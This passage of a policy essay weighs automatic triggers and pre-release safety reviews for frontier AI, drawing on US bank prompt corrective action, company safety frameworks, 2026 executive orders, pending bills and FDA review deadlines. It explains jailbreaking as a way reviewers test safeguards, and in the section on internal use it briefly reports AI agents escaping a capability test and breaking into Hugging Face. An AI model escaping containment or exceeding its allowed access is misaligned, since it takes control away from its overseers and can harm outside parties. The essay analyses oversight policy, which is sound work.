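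Testing can be weak without anyone being dishonest. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its own safety policy in 2024, it found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company disclosed this itself and thought a serious underestimate was unlikely. But if a high score had triggered automatic suspension, the same omissions could have helped the company avoid it by lowering the scores.

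### Prompt corrective action in US banking

Congress has tried automatic responses in banking, and they have been in force during two waves of bank failures. After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, critics blamed regulators for acting too late against failing banks. GAO proposed a "tripwire system" that would tie forceful action to specific unsafe practices. In December 1991 Congress adopted a version called prompt corrective action, but tied the mandatory steps mainly to a bank's capital.

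Capital is roughly what a bank owns minus what it owes. A bank with $100 million in assets and $92 million in debts has $8 million of capital, so it can lose up to $8 million and still repay everyone. If it fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) covers insured deposits from a fund that banks pay into. Prompt corrective action is meant to deal with troubled banks at the lowest long-term cost to that fund.

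The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1831o* sets out five capital categories and attaches harsher consequences to each lower one. Regulators set most of the thresholds between categories. The table gives the thresholds in force in 2011, from GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). The total and Tier 1 ratios compare capital with assets weighted by risk, and Tier 1 counts only the most reliable capital, mainly shareholders' equity. The leverage ratio compares Tier 1 capital with unweighted assets.

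| Category | Total / Tier 1 / leverage ratio | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | At least 10% / 6% / 5% | The bank may not pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalized |
| Adequately capitalized | At least 8% / 4% / 4% | The same ban on dividends |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8%, 4% or 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, generally within 45 days, and may not grow or open branches without an accepted plan |
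| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6%, 3% or 3% | The regulator must take at least one listed action, and the bank needs permission to pay executives bonuses |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | The regulator must put the bank into receivership within 90 days, or justify another course |

All four degrees of automaticity appear in this statute. The ban on dividends binds the bank directly. The regulator of a significantly undercapitalized bank has a duty to act, with a presumption in favor of three measures. It must order the bank to sell shares or merge, limit its dealings with affiliated companies, and cap the interest it pays on deposits, unless it determines that these steps would not serve the law's purpose. Regulators also have the power to treat a bank more strictly than its capital requires if they find, after a hearing, that it is in an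 unsafe condition, but they have no power to treat it as healthier than its capital shows.

The 90-day rule has exceptions, but Congress made them awkward to use. A regulator that wants to avoid a receivership, in which the FDIC takes over a failed bank, must get the FDIC's agreement and document why another action would work better. That decision expires after 90 days, when the regulator must make a new one or close the bank. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized on average during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it entered the category, the regulator must appoint a receiver unless it and the FDIC agree that the bank has positive net worth, is following its plan, is profitable or becoming so, and is reducing its share of bad loans. The heads of both agencies must also certify that they don't expect the bank to fail. In practice, a regulator can put off closing a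 bank for about a year, but it must repeatedly document its reasons for the delay.

Regulators also face an automatic review. If a bank failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, the regulator's inspector general must report on why it happened and how well the agency supervised the bank, generally within six months. This review is worth copying in AI law, whether or not automatic suspensions are, because it would not mistakenly keep any model off the market and would make officials explain why they didn't use a power they had to prevent a disaster.

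### The results after 2008

Few banks failed in the decade before the financial crisis, so the crisis was the first real test. From the start of 2006 to September 2010, GAO counted 569 banks that fell into one of the three lowest categories, of which 270 failed. Another 223 were still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks at the end of the period. Another 46 had dissolved with little or no loss to the fund, usually through a merger, and only 30 had fully recovered. A further 25 banks failed without first being classed as undercapitalized.

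The capital trigger was good at detecting failing banks, but it detected them late. It flagged 270 of the 295 banks that failed, or about 92%, and few of the banks it flagged turned out to be fine. But nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalized for two quarters or less when they failed, and all 270 failures cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for banks that failed without going through the process. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO found that the process was associated with losses 1 to 3 percentage points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

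Capital falls late because a bank usually has bad loans or weak management for some time before losses reduce its capital. GAO tested other indicators and found that several gave one to two years' warning. A rise of one standard deviation in nonperforming loans raised a bank's chance of failing within a year from 2.8% to 7.8%. A model that combined several indicators estimated an average failure risk in early 2008 of about 20% for banks that later failed without triggering the process, compared with 3% for healthy banks.

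These results count heavily against relying on one number. They are weaker evidence on whether automatic rules work, because every bank in the comparison was under the same law. If the law led banks to hold more capital and so avoid trouble altogether, a comparison of failed banks would not show that benefit. FDIC officials told GAO that banks did often hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds. They also said the process helped state regulators close banks despite heavy pressure to give them more time, and attracted higher bids for failed banks because buyers had notice and could inspect the books. These officials run the system, so their testimony should be discounted somewhat, but it supports the second and third premises.

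The alternative, leaving regulators free to act early, worked poorly in the same crisis. More than 80% of the banks that failed had been on a regulatory watch list, for over a year on average. Yet in many cases regulators took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days before the bank failed or its capital triggered prompt corrective action. The Federal Reserve OIG (2011), the central bank's inspector general, concluded in a joint review that regulators had applied prompt corrective action appropriately, and attributed its limited effect to its reliance on capital and the severity of the downturn.

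A neighboring section of the same banking law allows a rough comparison. It covers management, pay and asset quality, and since 1994 regulators have had considerable flexibility over whether to use it. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) reports that Federal Reserve officials said they had not used it to step up action against a bank, and FDIC officials said they had done so only three times since January 2018. One reason is that the section doesn't cover banks' parent companies. Even so, a power that regulators use this rarely provides little protection.

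### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023 without its capital level triggering any of these automatic responses. At the end of 2022, its parent company had a common equity ratio of 12%, above the average for similar-sized banks, and GAO describes the bank's capital as strong. Signature Bank, which failed two days later, was in the top capital category, "well capitalized". The FDIC estimated the combined cost of the two failures at $22.5 billion.

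SVB had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), one of the automatic reviews that the 1991 law requires, puts the unrealized losses at about $17.7 billion by the end of 2022. Most of these losses were on bonds that the bank had classified as held to maturity, and capital ratios leave out such losses. About 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money.

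On March 8, SVB announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion on March 9 and asked for another $100 billion on March 10, when the state closed the bank. A 90-day deadline can't help when a bank collapses in two days.

Discretionary enforcement did no better. Federal Reserve examiners had repeatedly warned SVB about its management of risk and cash, and the bank had three times as many open concerns as the average for its group. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2023) recounts that the examiners began work on an enforcement action in the summer of 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed. The FDIC took enforcement action against Signature one day before that bank failed, although some of the FDIC's recommendations had been open since 2018.

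In 2011, GAO urged regulators to consider triggers based on other signs of trouble. They considered the idea and dropped it, and in 2024 GAO asked Congress to consider requiring such triggers. Federal Reserve officials defended discretion, saying examiners need to adapt to each bank and to new risks. FDIC officials accepted that more triggers could help but said the warning signs from the last crisis may not matter in the next one. That objection is even stronger for AI, where people may not have foreseen this year's dangerous capability two years ago. It supports updating the triggers often and letting officials go beyond them, but it doesn't justify letting officials do nothing when a known warning sign appears.

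Automatic rules are also harder to apply to large firms. Some officials and an industry group told GAO in 2011 that large banks were more likely than small ones to receive money or extra time. In March 2023 the Treasury Secretary invoked an exception for risks to the whole financial system, which let the FDIC protect even the uninsured deposits at SVB and Signature. Nearly all frontier AI developers are large, and other businesses depend on their models, so this difficulty would arise almost every time an automatic rule for AI was triggered.

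AI regulators would also start with much less information. Every insured bank reports its capital each quarter under common accounting rules, but no comparable figure exists for the danger of an AI model. If a trigger as well defined as bank capital could miss the trouble at Silicon Valley Bank, a single benchmark score will miss some dangerous models too.

### What companies promised to do at a threshold

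Since 2023, frontier developers have made voluntary if-then commitments in their safety frameworks, promising to take a certain step if a model reaches a certain capability. These commitments resemble the strictest degree of automaticity, a duty on the developer, except that the developer writes the duty and can change it.

The best known was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advanced faster than its safety procedures.

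The first strains on the promise were small. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. The explanation is reasonable and the delay hardly matters, but a bank that misses a deadline under the 1991 law can't respond by doubling it.

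Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, says the new version dropped the commitment to pause but did not lower any safeguards already in place. The strictest measures became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, explains that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The argument is that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

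Anthropic still promises to delay in one situation. If it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Otherwise, the chief executive and one other officer decide whether the risks are acceptable. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the decision relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. In banking terms, Anthropic has mostly replaced a duty to pause with a power to do so, and added a requirement to publish its reasons.

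People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. The person who led the rewrite argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had never truly been "binding ourselves to the mast", but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving that impression. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it did break its commitments. Ayobami had already found a footnote in the March 2025 version that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reached a threshold without adequate ones. The footnote gives the company's account some support, but it also made the original commitment weaker than it sounded.

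OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, was more definite about deployment. The company could release a model only if it rated the risk remaining after safeguards as medium or lower, and could develop it further only if it rated that risk as high or lower. A revision in April 2025 allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that the framework still requires the company to slow or stop work on systems it "cannot sufficiently safeguard". The commitment has had some effect, since OpenAI had paused some internal work on Astra the month before, but the company still decides which safeguards are sufficient.

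Google DeepMind promised less from the start. Under its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, if safeguards were not ready in time, the company would either pause deployment or development or apply additional protocols, so it did not have to pause. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Ayobami notes that an internal Google DeepMind council reviews how the company carries out the framework, and that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the accompanying safety documentation it had promised to publish.

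By April 2025, all three companies had reserved some right to do less if a competitor went ahead. This supports the first premise, since the companies cite competitive pressure as a reason to keep their commitments flexible. It also shows the limits of the second premise, because a rule holds under pressure only if the people under pressure can't rewrite it. A law that applied to all the major developers would remove much of this excuse. Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers and judge their safety arguments. Lehane calls for mandatory national requirements and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Companies have their own reasons to want rules that also bind their rivals, but the argument here supports such rules too.

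SB 53 requires developers to follow their published frameworks, but Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents. California may therefore be unable to enforce a promise made in the better-known policy. A national law would greatly weaken the competitive argument but not eliminate it, because it can't bind developers in other countries.

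The same history is less encouraging for rules with fixed numerical triggers. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. The person who led the rewrite had been pushing for the change for about a year, so it was not a sudden reaction to that model. Still, Anthropic says in the new policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. A legislature would face the same difficulty and find it harder to correct a mistake.

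The most useful feature to borrow from banking is probably the way the 1991 law handles exceptions. An AI statute could require an official to restrict a model once specified warning signs appear, unless a second agency agrees in writing that another response would be safer. Each exception would expire after a few months unless the second agency agreed to renew it. The official could still act earlier on other evidence. This would reduce the damage from a poorly chosen trigger, because officials could act before it was reached or, with the second agency's agreement, hold off afterward.

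## Mandatory safety review before deployment

A safety review has to finish before deployment, so it works best with an early trigger such as training compute. The term covers three arrangements of increasing strictness. In the mildest, the developer reviews its own model and publishes or files a report, without needing anyone's approval. California's SB 53 imposes this duty. The Great American AI Act, the House discussion draft, would require large developers nationwide to publish safety reports before deploying new frontier models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In the middle arrangement, a government body tests the model and gives advice, but the developer still decides whether to deploy it. In the strictest, the developer needs the government's approval, as it would under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, according to Hashim,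 Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

| Form of review | Who decides on release | If the findings are bad | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer reviews and reports | Developer | The developer may still release, unless its own framework forbids it | SB 53: duty, in force |
| Government evaluates without a veto | Developer | The developer may still release, but must explain its response | OpenAI's blueprint: proposal |
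| Government approves | Public authority | The authority can refuse, and the model stays off the market | MONITOR Act: bill |

A law could trigger a review automatically under any of these forms. Only the approval form also keeps the model off the market automatically, because the developer cannot release it until an official approves it.

### What reviewers do

Reviewers need more access to the model than an ordinary customer has. Customers use the model with its safeguards in place, so a refusal shows little about what the model could do for someone who got around them. Reviewers therefore need a version with reduced safeguards, as well as enough computing power to let it work on hard problems for a long time. They may also need the weights or the training data. This access creates a risk of theft, so the reviewer has to protect the model at least as well as the developer does.

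With the model's safeguards removed, reviewers test for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or helping with biological weapons, and give the model the tools a serious attacker would have. They then restore the safeguards and try to defeat them, because the review must also establish whether an attacker could get past them. A common method is jailbreaking, or writing prompts that trick a model into doing something its developer trained it to refuse.

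The reviewers give their judgment in a written report. A useful report describes the risk that remains with safeguards in place, for the kind of release the developer plans, and lists what the reviewers lacked the time or means to test. Someone then decides whether to release the model, release it to fewer people, or wait.

Timing the tests is difficult. Reviewers can measure capabilities on an unfinished model, but they can only test safeguards properly once the developer has built them, which is often shortly before launch. A review at that point is the most accurate but leaves the least time to fix any problems it finds.

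### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is the closest thing the United States has to a federal review. It relies on cooperation throughout. Under the order, several agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".

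Under Trump's AI executive order, developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "trusted partners", who get early access partly to help protect critical infrastructure. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

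The order's text places the 30 days before release to trusted partners, not before public release as press reports often say, so the government may have somewhat longer before the public gets the model. The order explicitly denies agencies the authority to create a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for AI models. Officials therefore lack even a discretionary power of review, since they can neither demand a model nor delay one. The threshold also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify unless it was also good at breaking into computers.

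The agencies had 60 days to write a voluntary framework setting out the details. An official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). More than a month later, the White House had still not published it, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports.

Outsiders know about the framework mostly from anonymous sources. These sources told Axios, for its *Scoop* of August 4, 2026, that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the 30 days, the government would keep models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them, and log who did. Various officials would carry out the review instead of a single office. Officials encouraged companies to submit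 models as close as possible to public release.

The framework leaves out open-weight models, although the order does not. This exemption is odd because nobody can recall published weights, so a review before release matters more for an open model than for any other kind. The likely defense is that open developers tend to be smaller and the government did not want to burden them. It could reduce that burden without exempting them all by making their review less expensive or limiting it to the most capable open models.

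Companies have had trouble working out what they are supposed to do under the framework. The White House showed them the final document at a meeting in early August but did not let them copy or photograph it, according to another Axios *Scoop* (2026), published on September 9. They still did not know exactly which models it covered, and one source summed up the definition as "you know what I mean". They also did not know how to approach the government or who would review the models.

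Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 27 other groups, from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, asked the president to publish the White House AI framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accept that the government may need to withhold some parts, but argue that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

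There are decent reasons to keep the hacking tests themselves secret. A developer could train a model on published questions, and foreign governments might learn from a published threshold what American agencies worry about. The case for hiding the procedure is much weaker, because a company can't prepare for a threshold it has never seen. The order lets agencies share test results with developers where appropriate, which helps a little.

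Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI companies. The NSA could still make the final decision.

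The review may be less voluntary in practice than on paper. In June the government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company on security before they became available again. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that officials also worked closely with OpenAI before it launched GPT-5.6 in July, and that Google gave the government early access to a model that month. A company that has seen a rival's products temporarily withdrawn has a good reason to cooperate. But this pressure depends on who is in office and which companies they want to pressure, and developers have no published standard to appeal to.

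### The September order and accord

On September 29, Trump signed another order, which tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". He also announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control they agreed to: companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of the board oversee it all.

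As Mascellino describes them, none of the layers is a condition of release. The accord creates no legal requirements either, though Trump called it morally binding. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This summary slightly understates the outside auditor's role, but a company could comply with the whole accord and still release a model that its auditor had never seen.

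### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day Trump signed the June order, calls for a law requiring the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would test their capabilities and safeguards, describe the risk of the system as deployed, and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

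The plan would require developers to submit to evaluation but not to act on the results. Most of the pressure to act would come from publicity and the threat of a lawsuit. A company that ignored a clear warning from CAISI would have to do so in public, and if the model then caused a disaster, the warning would be strong evidence in court. OpenAI says the law should not give developers blanket protection from liability, which matters because such protection would remove the threat of a lawsuit.

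Two provisions weaken even this requirement. It would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. CAISI would then have a fixed time for each evaluation, and if it ran out of time because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model "without penalty". If CAISI were underfunded, the requirement would either never start or lapse whenever the agency fell behind. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, likewise writes in its critique of the blueprint that the requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

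OpenAI has an obvious interest in a review that can't stop its products, and it also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Still, its reasons deserve an answer. If CAISI could hold a model indefinitely by being slow, a budget cut or a vindictive official could shut down a company's business without anyone finding the model dangerous. A new agency that can only advise is also easier to set up than one whose mistakes can cost companies billions. These reasons support a deadline and a modest start, but they don't justify leaving CAISI unable to stop a release after its tests have found a serious danger.

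Making findings public also requires someone who is free to publish them. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the president's AI order. Under OpenAI's plan the developer would publish the findings, but if CAISI could not comment publicly, readers could not tell whether the developer had summarized them fairly.

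### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that appears much stricter. The bill contains no safety criteria for deployment, although Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes it as a ban on deploying a model until it meets such criteria.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Secretary of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing program. Developers would have to participate and hand over what the Secretary requested, which could include code, training data and weights. Anyone who deployed a covered system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The program would test models with methods at least as strong as the jailbreaks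 expected in the real world and give each developer a report on the risks found.

The bill would require developers to have their models tested, and the ban would enforce that requirement. It sets no pass mark and gives no official the power to refuse a release because of a bad result, so a developer could release a model the day after receiving a report that called it extremely dangerous. The sponsors seem to have intended this as a first stage. Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, which could include licensing requirements, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

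The bill also sets no deadline for the tests and doesn't define "participate". If a developer participates by enrolling and answering requests, it may release the model before the tests are complete. If participation means completing the whole evaluation, a slow program could delay the release indefinitely. The bill has no transition period either, so for up to 90 days after it became law, developers would have to participate in a program that might not exist yet.

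Over a year, the minimum fine of $1 million a day would take 73% of the revenue of a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, but about 0.7% for a company with $50 billion. The larger company might treat that as a cost of doing business, although the bill allows larger fines.

The bill has made no visible progress. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action after the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it, and AGORA's entry for the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) classes it as proposed. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

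### Newer bills with a power to block

Proposals from late 2026 would fill the gap that Hawley and Blumenthal left. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published principles that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

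By early December there were three detailed proposals. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The MONITOR Act has the strictest approval requirement, because no advanced model could be released without approval. Private verification organizations would do much of the checking. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also includes a power to block releases, but no binding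 federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors had published an outline two weeks before the discussion draft, in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but point out that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. Several generations of models could come out in that time. The delay is hard to avoid if the government first has to hire people who can do the testing, which is a reason to fund CAISI now, before Congress agrees on its powers.

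### When the reviewer runs out of time

A legislature has to choose whether a model can be released when its safety review is late. If officials only have the power to block a release, the developer can go ahead until they act, whereas a requirement for approval keeps the model from being released until they approve it. The two rules can have almost the same effect when reviews finish on time. But a new and overworked agency will often be late, so the choice between them may matter more than anything else in the law.

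Each default gives somebody a reason to delay. If release follows automatically after a deadline, a developer gains by sending incomplete documents, answering questions slowly and submitting the model when the reviewer is busiest. If the model has to wait for approval, officials have little reason to hurry, because the public will blame them for a disaster caused by a model they approved, but few people will notice the benefits lost when a model arrives six months late.

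American drug law uses both defaults. A company that wants to test a new drug on people sends its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may begin after 30 days unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold. The FDA can impose one if, for example, the trial would expose volunteers to an unreasonable and significant risk, or if the application contains too little information to judge the risk. A hold reverses the default, so the trial can't go ahead until the FDA allows it. A company can't sell a drug until the FDA approves it, even if the agency misses its deadline for deciding.

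The FDA's 30-day rule resembles OpenAI's proposal, but it is much safer. The FDA can stop the trial, whereas CAISI could only advise. The FDA can also put a trial on hold because information is missing, so a company gains nothing by submitting an incomplete application. A first trial typically involves a few dozen volunteers who have agreed to the risk, while a popular AI model can reach millions of people within days. Most of those people will not have agreed to the risk, and some will be harmed by the model without using it.

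Deadlines can affect decisions even when missing one has no legal effect. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees toward the cost of FDA reviews, and in return the agency has worked to target dates for deciding on new drugs. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched up in the weeks just before these dates. It also compared drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline with drugs approved at other times.

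| Later problem | Odds compared with other drugs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the most serious kind on a label | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one dosage form | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are very wide because safety withdrawals are rare, and FDA staff disputed the study's data and conclusion in a letter to the same journal. Another possible explanation is that reviewers take longer over difficult drugs, which would then reach the deadline more often and would cause more trouble later even without one. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline. The pattern is probably real, but it is less clear that the deadlines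 caused it.

Faster reviews also save lives. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) estimated that quicker access to drugs under the 1992 law saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that later proved unsafe took away at most 56,000. But that law paid for more reviewers as well as setting deadlines, and an AI law that set a deadline without funding reviewers would copy only the riskier part.

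The best default for AI is probably a version of the 30-day rule that gives the reviewer the power to delay release. The review period would start when the developer had supplied everything on a published list. If the period ran out, the developer could release the model to vetted customers, but not to the general public or as open weights. The reviewer could extend the hold by giving written reasons, and the extension would expire after a fixed time. A slow agency could then delay a full release but couldn't cut off all revenue from the model, and a developer that was slow to supply the required material would only delay its own review. The agency might abuse the extension by claiming that every submission was incomplete, so a court or a second agency would need to be able to overrule it quickly.

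### Whether CAISI could do the work

CAISI already tests frontier models with companies' cooperation. A mandatory review would require it to test every qualifying model on schedule, including those from companies that would prefer not to have their models tested.

OpenAI's list of what CAISI would need first includes a permanent legal basis, reliable funding, faster hiring at competitive pay, secure computers for classified tests, and staff and data from the national security agencies. CAISI may currently lack these. Classified data matters most for weapons, because a reviewer can't easily judge whether a model's advice on a pathogen is dangerous without experts who know what works, and much of that knowledge is secret. The Great American AI Act would close some of CAISI's gaps. It would establish CAISI in law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's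 inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

A rough calculation shows how much capacity a deadline requires. The Institute for Security and Technology counts about five frontier developers. Suppose each releases a qualifying model every two months and each review occupies one team for 30 days. The 30 reviews a year would then take 900 days of work, or about two and a half teams' worth, so three teams might seem enough.

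Three review teams wouldn't be enough, because developers don't space their releases evenly. If releases came at random times, all three teams would be busy when about 28% of new models arrived. If models could be released by default after 30 days, those models, about eight a year, would go out without a full review. Five teams would cut the share to about 7%, or two models a year, but would have no model to review half the time. Real releases cluster more than random ones, since companies often hurry to answer a rival's launch. A legislature that wants reliable reviews therefore has to pay for staff who sometimes have nothing urgent to do, which budget committees tend to dislike.

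Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle at this scale. If CAISI spent the whole $100 million on 30 reviews, each would get about $3.3 million. CAISI would also have to write standards and handle incident reports, but even half that amount per review would pay for a serious set of tests. Skilled people are scarcer than money because the developers want to hire them too. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with so few developers, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. OpenAI would like to build such an industry for its periodic assessments.

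Thirty days may also be too short for some questions. Reviewers can run automated hacking tests many times in a few days if they have enough computing power. But testing whether novices do better at real laboratory work with a model's help requires recruiting people and waiting for cells to grow, which could take the whole period. A law could have reviewers start the slow tests on an early version of the model and use the last 30 days for safeguards. That is harder under the White House framework, which favors nearly finished models.

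### Updates to released models

Developers keep changing a model after release by training it further, connecting it to new tools and adjusting its filters. A law that required a full review after every change would overwhelm any reviewer and delay safety fixes. But if only the first version needed a review, a developer could submit a weak model, pass the review, and improve the model after release.

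Most proposals put off defining when a new version of a model needs another evaluation. OpenAI wants clear thresholds for this but does not suggest any. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give an official 180 days to define a "substantial" modification, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026).

Any definition of a change that requires a new review should compare the new version with the last version reviewed, not the last one released. Suppose a law requires a new review when a model's success rate on a hacking test rises by more than five percentage points. If each update is compared only with the previous release, a developer could raise the rate from 20% to 40% in five updates of four points each without triggering a review. If each update is compared with the last reviewed version, the second would trigger a review because the total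 increase would be eight points. The definition should also cover weakened safeguards, because removing a filter can greatly increase what users can do with a model even if the model's capabilities stay the same.

### Internal use before release

Most of these reviews would come too late to cover internal deployment. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, the June order times its review by counting back from the release to trusted partners, and OpenAI's mandatory evaluation comes before public release. OpenAI's plan does cover powerful internal systems, but through periodic assessments by outside organizations instead of a review before use.

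Of the three December proposals, the SAFE AI Act addresses internal deployment most directly, because it would have government evaluators test models beforehand. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups also asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". A narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have federal evaluators test whether a model can do AI research on its own and let them request figures on how much of a developer's work AI does without human review, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

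Extending the review to internal use would slow research far more than reviewing only finished models, because developers train many experimental versions that never become products. The law would need a higher threshold for internal use, or a shorter review focused on what the model could reach if it misbehaved, such as the internet, the company's code and its own weights.

Even that would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents escaped during a capability test, which is what a review consists of. Government testers would face the same danger with the same models. A review law therefore also needs to require someone to check that the test environment can contain the model before anyone reduces its safeguards and asks it to hack.

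## Whether developers can fairly assess themselves

Under SB 53, the developer is the only one that has to judge whether its model is dangerous. Critics object that no company should decide this about its own product. Their argument has four premises:

1. A developer makes money and keeps up with its rivals by releasing models.
2. That interest biases which tests it runs, how hard it tests, and how it reads the results.
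3. Internal safeguards, such as a safety committee, don't remove the bias.
4. An outsider would do better.

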